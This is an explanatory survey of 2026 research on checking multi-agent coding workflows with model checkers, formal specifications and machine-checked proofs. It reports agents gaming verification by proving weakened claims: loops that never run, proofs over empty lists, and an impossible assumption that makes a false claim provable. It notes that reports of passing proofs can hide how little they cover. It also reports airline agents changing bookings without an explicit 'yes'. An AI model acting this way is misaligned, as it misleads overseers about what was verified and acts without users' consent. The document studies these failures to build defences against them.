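A reviewer and a writer can deadlock, with the reviewer waiting for a new patch while the writer waits for a verdict. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for such failures before the agents start. A model writes a plan for how the agents will exchange messages and share resources. A program called a model checker then explores every possible order of events within set limits. If it finds a deadlock, it returns the sequence of events that causes it, and the model repairs the plan.

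Xia and colleagues tried this on 48 simulated tasks. Six of the 16 kinds of task involved software, such as integrating code or running a build pipeline. Thirty plans passed on the first attempt, and the rest needed at most four repairs. In one recurring mistake, a coordinating agent stopped after the expected number of messages while another agent still had a retry to send.

On 15 of the tasks, agents got stuck in 14.1% of runs when their plans had passed the checker and 31.1% when they hadn't. In the larger experiment, agents that could only chat got stuck in 32.6% of runs, compared with 8.8% for agents with a checked plan and a monitor. The chat agents also had no locks to stop them using the same resource at once, so the gap can't be attributed to prose alone. Under stricter control, with a mediator handling all coordination, only 4.5% of runs got stuck, but 44.7% met every objective,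 compared with 81.5% under the monitor.

Checking the plan rules out deadlock only within the limits of the search, and only if the agents follow the plan. The monitor blocks messages to the wrong agent, but it doesn't enforce the order of the steps. Xia and colleagues chose not to guarantee that the work will end, because they consider a reviewer that keeps rejecting code a legitimate part of a workflow.

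In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) present software that takes one script the developer writes for the whole group and derives a separate program for each agent. They give a computer-checked proof that these programs can't deadlock if every model call returns an answer and every loop eventually ends, so they don't search for deadlocks. They didn't test the method on coding.

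In their opening example, a planner sends its plan separately to a reviewer and an executor, so the executor can carry out a bad plan before the criticism arrives. The agents follow the workflow, but it doesn't require the reviewer's approval before execution. A small arithmetic experiment shows more clearly that valid coordination doesn't guarantee correct work. GPT-4.1 wrote a valid workflow on the first attempt in all ten runs, but only six of the workflows computed the right answer.

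Session types are rules for who may send what, and when. Programmers normally check them before a program runs, but they can't check a language model that way. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) therefore gives the model only the tools allowed at the current step. In simulated airline conversations where customers resisted confirming a change, a standard agent changed bookings without an explicit "yes" in 13 of 50 tasks with GPT-4.1 and 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5. An agent using Concordat never did, but this was guaranteed because the same test for "yes" controlled the tools and scored the result. A coding system could withhold the merge tool until a reviewer approved, but Sikaroudi tested only airline tasks.

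Developers can also check the diagram of a workflow before running it. *Agentproof* (2026) does this for four popular agent frameworks. Among 18 selected workflows, it often found dead ends, unreachable exits and missing human approvals. It does not check whether a model's statements are true.

### A guaranteed verdict may be worthless

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, prove that a workflow will end even if a late failure can send it back to an earlier step. Each step has a maximum number of attempts, and the whole workflow has a maximum number of repairs, *R*. A repair restores the attempts of the steps it reopens, so the most attempts the workflow can make is

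(R + 1) × the sum of the steps' attempt limits.

If each pass through the workflow allows the writer three attempts, the tests two and the reviewer two, that is at most seven attempts per pass. A limit of two repairs allows three passes, so at most 21 attempts in total. The repair limit has to cover the whole workflow, because if each step had its own limit, two steps could keep reopening each other and resetting each other's limits.

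They also prove that no step can count as done without a recorded verdict from a separate check, but the verdict can still be wrong if the check is flawed. When they tested the checks in their own published collection, they found 47 that would pass even if the material to be examined was missing. One was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for citations to a fixed set of law reports, so it never examined invented citations to any others. A script that blocks a merge when a review lists a serious bug has the same weakness, because it would allow the merge if the review were empty.

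The checks that Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work. When the researchers then damaged work in new ways, the same checks wrongly accepted 23.3% of it.

Their system lets a model act as a judge only alongside a fixed check, and both must approve. Adding the model therefore can't increase false acceptances, but it can increase false rejections. Deekshith and colleagues removed their reviewer's veto for that reason.

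## Specifications and machine-checked proofs

A writer agent can also send its code with a machine-readable proof that the code has a stated property. A small program called a proof checker rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow, so the verdict on that property doesn't depend on a reviewer agent's opinion. Unlike a test, a proof can cover every input.

In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee proposed proof-carrying code as a way for an operating system to run small programs from untrusted sources inside its most privileged part. The system published a safety policy, for example that a network traffic filter may read only the packet it received, and whoever supplied a program attached a proof that it obeyed the policy. The operating system worked out from the program itself what the proof had to show, so nobody could pass off a proof about a different program. Finding the proof might take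 a lot of work, but checking it was quick, and the system didn't need to trust whoever had found it.

This arrangement suits language models, which can write long arguments but often make mistakes in them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is one of their best uses, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent has to try again. A hallucinated step wastes time but can't get the code approved.

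However, the checker confirms only that the program meets its specification, the formal statement of what it must do. The specification may leave out most of what people wanted.

### Sorting a list by emptying it

Suppose the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list is useless, but it can be proved to meet this specification because an empty list has no items out of order. Requiring the output to have the same elements as the input, each occurring the same number of times, fixes the specification.

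| What the specification requires | A wrong program that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | Return an empty list |
| The output is in order and has the same distinct values as the input | Drop repeats, so that 3, 1, 3 becomes 1, 3 |
| The output is in order and has each value as many times as the input | None, if the items are plain numbers and the program finishes |
| As above, but only for inputs with at most one item | Return the input unchanged |

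The last row fails because of the precondition, which states the inputs that the claim covers. The others concern the postcondition, which states what must be true at the end. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, write the whole claim for a program P as

for all states s and t: if φ(s) holds and P takes s to t, then ψ(s, t) holds,

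where φ is the precondition and ψ the postcondition. A program that runs forever never reaches a final state t, so it satisfies every claim of this form. Showing that the program finishes takes a separate proof.

Even the repaired specification may be too weak for a real task. A company that sorts invoices by date may expect invoices from the same day to stay in the order staff entered them. The specification doesn't require this, and a proof checker can't detect the missing requirement.

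### Clover's six checks

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to catch weak specifications automatically. The system checks whether a program, its English description and its formal annotations (the precondition and postcondition) all agree with one another. It uses GPT-4 and Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

In five of the six checks, GPT-4 gets one of these items and tries to recreate another from it. If the annotations require only that the output be ordered, GPT-4 has too little information to recreate a program that sorts its input, and the mismatch shows that the annotations are incomplete. The sixth check is the ordinary proof that the code satisfies its annotations.

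The researchers wrote 60 textbook-level programs and four faulty versions of each, for example with a weakened postcondition or a changed description. The results below are based on up to ten attempts at each check.

| Check | How Clover compares the result | Correct versions passed, of 60 | Faulty versions caught, of 240 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Code satisfies annotations | Dafny proof | 60 | 0 |
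| Recreate code from annotations | Outputs on five inputs | 57 | 67 |
| Recreate annotations from description | Dafny proof that the two sets are equivalent | 53 | 204 |
| Recreate description from annotations | GPT-4's opinion | 60 | 78 |
| Recreate code from description | Outputs on five inputs | 56 | 114 |
| Recreate description from code | GPT-4's opinion | 60 | 137 |

All 240 faulty versions passed the ordinary proof, because the researchers had designed them to. Each failed at least one of the other checks, so Clover accepted none of them. It accepted 52 of the 60 correct versions, or 87%. In the most effective check, GPT-4 wrote annotations from the English description and Dafny compared them with the originals. When GPT-4 compared two descriptions itself, it often overlooked missing or added information unless the descriptions contradicted each other.

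Clover also found mistakes in an existing collection of Dafny programs. It rejected nine of the 33 programs it could handle, and six of those nine programs contained mistakes. Five had descriptions that contradicted their preconditions, and one had a postcondition that was too weak.

The programs were tiny, and the method needs a description precise enough to determine a single output for every input. It also tests only whether the three items agree, so if the English description is wrong and the writer agent follows it faithfully, all six checks can pass.

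Later projects have mostly worked on parts of this problem. Zhai and colleagues mention AutoVerus, which organises the writing and repair of proofs for Rust programs, and VERINA, a benchmark that scores code, specifications and proofs separately. In their own study, they examine whether agents write specifications that cover enough.

### KleverBench and the loop that never runs

Zhai and colleagues use K, a framework in which experts write down the rules of a programming language once. K can then run programs under those rules and check proofs about them.

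One of their examples is a loop that adds *n* to a running total *s*, lowers *n* by one and repeats until *n* reaches zero. The agent has to find a summary that is true at every pass: from a total of S and a counter of M, the loop will end with S + M(M + 1)/2. After one pass, the total is S + M and the counter is M − 1, so the summary now predicts

(S + M) + (M − 1)M/2 = S + M(M + 1)/2.

The prediction hasn't changed, so the summary holds for every starting value from zero up. An agent could avoid this reasoning by claiming only that the summary holds when the counter starts at zero, because the loop then never runs and the proof is trivial.

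The researchers' benchmark, KleverBench, rejects such shortcuts. An agent receives a program and the rules of its language, then writes the claim that K must prove. Before running the proof, the benchmark checks that the claim contains the supplied program, describes the final state in the required form and doesn't add forbidden rules. It also tests the precondition against specific inputs that the claim has to cover, but it can only try a limited number, so a claim might still exclude others.

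The benchmark has 31 programs. In the hardest version, familiar symbols change meaning (a minus sign adds, for example), so agents have to reason from the supplied rules instead of habit. The researchers used it to test a "kit" of written procedures that experts had compiled by diagnosing earlier failed proofs.

| Experiment | Model | Without the kit | With generic advice | With the kit |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
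| Earlier, all three versions | GPT-5.6 Luna | 270 of 372 | – | 312 of 372 |
| Controlled, swapped symbols | GPT-5.6 Luna | 15 of 31 | 15 of 31 | 19 of 31 |
| Controlled, swapped symbols | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 of 31 | 18 of 31 | 16 of 31 |

In the earlier comparison, agents scored 72.6% without the kit and 83.9% with it, but 28 of the attempts without it broke the rule against extra material, and another 28 proofs ran out of time. If all 56 had counted as successes, the agents without the kit would have scored 326, more than the 312 with it. The controlled experiment gave every agent the complete rules and added generic advice of the same length as the kit for comparison. None of the differences was statistically significant.

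Individual results were mixed. On one program, Luna's claim covered the full range of inputs with the kit, but without the kit it covered only a loop that never ran. On another program, the results were reversed. DeepSeek also reached its spending limit in 23 of 31 attempts with the kit, compared with 14 in each of the other conditions, which may have cancelled some of the benefit. This experiment doesn't show that saving expert experience for later agents works, though the idea is sensible.

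### Valid proofs, defective packages

Zhai and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol write a package for each of the 164 HumanEval problems, containing an implementation, a specification and a proof. Other agents then audited the packages in separate sessions. With the rules for Python supplied, 37 packages passed the first full audit without the kit and 97 with it. The researchers changed their tools and instructions along the way, so they don't attribute the difference to the kit.

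All 164 passed after two repairs. In one repaired package, a function split text at whitespace, but its specification recognised only four of Python's 29 whitespace characters. In the other, the proof connected a program for finding the largest prime factor to a set of equations, but nobody had proved that the equations gave the largest prime factor. K had accepted both proofs. A model also judged the final 164 passes, and the problems had shaped the kit, so the results don't predict how the method would do on new problems.

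To test the auditor more strictly, the researchers made a defective copy of each of 12 packages. Some copies had weak postconditions, and others had wrong language rules or proofs that didn't match the program. In one, the program was wrong, but an added rule skipped it and asserted the correct result. All 24 packages passed K's proof checker. GPT-5.6 Sol, which could run K and Python during the audit, identified all 12 defective packages and accepted all 12 sound ones, after two retries for service failures.

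That is much better than reviewer agents did on the repository changes in Cuadron and Gupta's study. The audited packages were far smaller, though, and the researchers chose them because their scope was easy to inspect. With only 12 defects, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 76% to 100%. The result is encouraging for having a program check the proof and a reviewer agent examine what the proof does not cover.

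The researchers' work on Optimism, a blockchain network, shows that a report of passing proofs can leave out how little they cover. The agent had to prove that six operations stop when the network is paused. It produced proofs for all six, but its proofs about withdrawals covered only an empty list of data. After two rounds of feedback, they covered lists of up to ten items. A message that all six proofs had passed would have been true both before and after the feedback.

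### Proofs for 123 libraries

Most software has no formal specification, and writing one used to take years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem built specifications from existing fuzz tests, small programs that try to crash a library. The open-source project behind each library had already decided that its code should survive such a test, and the specifications extended that requirement to every input up to a size limit.

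EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports Claude's proofs that 239 test programs from 123 libraries exit normally on any input smaller than 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Rocq, a proof checker, confirmed the proofs. The work took a few weeks.

The guarantee applies under these conditions:

| Part of the guarantee | Limit |
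|---|---|
| Code covered | What the 239 test programs can reach, not every function in the libraries |
| Compiled form | Programs for RISC-V, a family of processors |
| Execution | A single thread, with all library code built into the program |
| Environment | A model of Linux with a fixed memory budget |
| Input | Less than 64 MB |

The proofs are about the compiled program, so they don't depend on a model translating the source code into another language. But most servers and phones use other processors, and compiling the same library for one of those produces a different program, which the proofs don't cover.

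OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the length of the proofs at about 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion. Nobody will read that much text, and nobody needs to, because the checker verifies the proofs. The verification attempt also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, and Claude wrote fixes for them. Where Claude had to change a library first, the proof covers only the changed version and gives no assurance to people running the old one.

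"Exits normally" is a modest requirement. A library that ignored its input and stopped would meet it unless an assertion in the test checked the result. The property is still valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors, and specifying it takes little debate about what the software is for. OpenNET reports that part of the project went further, with a proof that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the format's published standard. That was possible because a detailed standard already existed, which is rarely the case for something like a startup's billing rules.

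### Agents that share proofs

Agents can also use proofs to build on one another's work. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University research group, describes Prove2Me, a platform where people and agents work in parallel on a tree of mathematical statements connected by proofs in the language Lean. An agent that needs an intermediate result can rely on another agent's checked proof without reading the argument or knowing how good the other agent is.

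Claude used the platform to produce the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic reports that the run took 11 days and produced 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean. If agents had reviewed the proof in prose instead, an error in one theorem could have spread to everything that depended on it, as unnoticed bugs did in the long chains of coding requests.

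The result shows that large groups of proofs can fit together, but it isn't a comparison of Prove2Me with agents that exchange prose. Fermat's Last Theorem also has an unusually clear specification. It fits on one line, and mathematicians agree on what it means. Two coding agents can exchange a checked proof that a function meets its specification and still disagree about whether another team can use the function, because the specification omits something that team needs.

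### Does the specification match the intention?

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) warn that a proof checker can't verify that a formal model matches the real program, or that a specification matches what people want. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with both problems, but their examples are concrete.

In one case, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of the consensus code in etcd, a database that keeps copies on several machines. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the original paper on that consensus method. This formal model passed every check but had little in common with etcd's code. Formal models written by leading language models scored near 100% on syntax and about 46% on matching the real system.

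Further work can close this gap. Category Labs, a blockchain developer, first proved a property of a model of its balance checks, and doing so exposed a bug before anyone had written the code. It later proved that the real C++ function was equivalent to the model. An easier method, which Tolmach and Klaus recommend, is to run the model and the program on the same generated inputs and compare the results. The Anthropic project did something similar with a new interpreter for part of Python, which behaved like the standard one on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs. OpenNET reports that the remaining 0.05%, about 850 programs, were known edge cases.

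Even a verified program relies on software outside the proof. A post on kirancodes.me describes a night of fuzzing a compression library written in Lean. Over more than 105 million runs, the fuzzing found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software the library needs to run.

Comparing a specification with an intention is harder, because the intention usually exists only in prose or in somebody's head. Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which a model had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model declared *x* to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. In another study they cite, 89.5% of an agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original mathematics.

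An agent rewarded for finished proofs has a reason to produce statements like these, since weaker statements are easier to prove. Reviewer agents catch some of them, but in a third study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, model judges missed a quarter of the faults in specifications that language models wrote for Rust programs. The K audits, with their perfect score, were therefore probably a favourable case.

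Reviewing a specification is a better task for the reviewer than reviewing the code, because the specification can be much shorter and the reviewer can test it by adding examples. For sorting, the reviewer would check that the specification accepts 1, 3, 3 as the output for 3, 1, 3 and rejects both 1, 3 and an empty list. A program can run these checks, so a failed check gives the reviewer evidence for a complaint.

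Someone still has to choose the examples. A specification for `parseExpiry` might require an error for any text that isn't a valid expiry time. The engineer asked only for login sessions to end on time, which doesn't settle whether a date without a time zone is valid. If the writer and reviewer agents both assume it is, the examples will agree with the specification, the proof will pass, and some users' sessions may end hours late.
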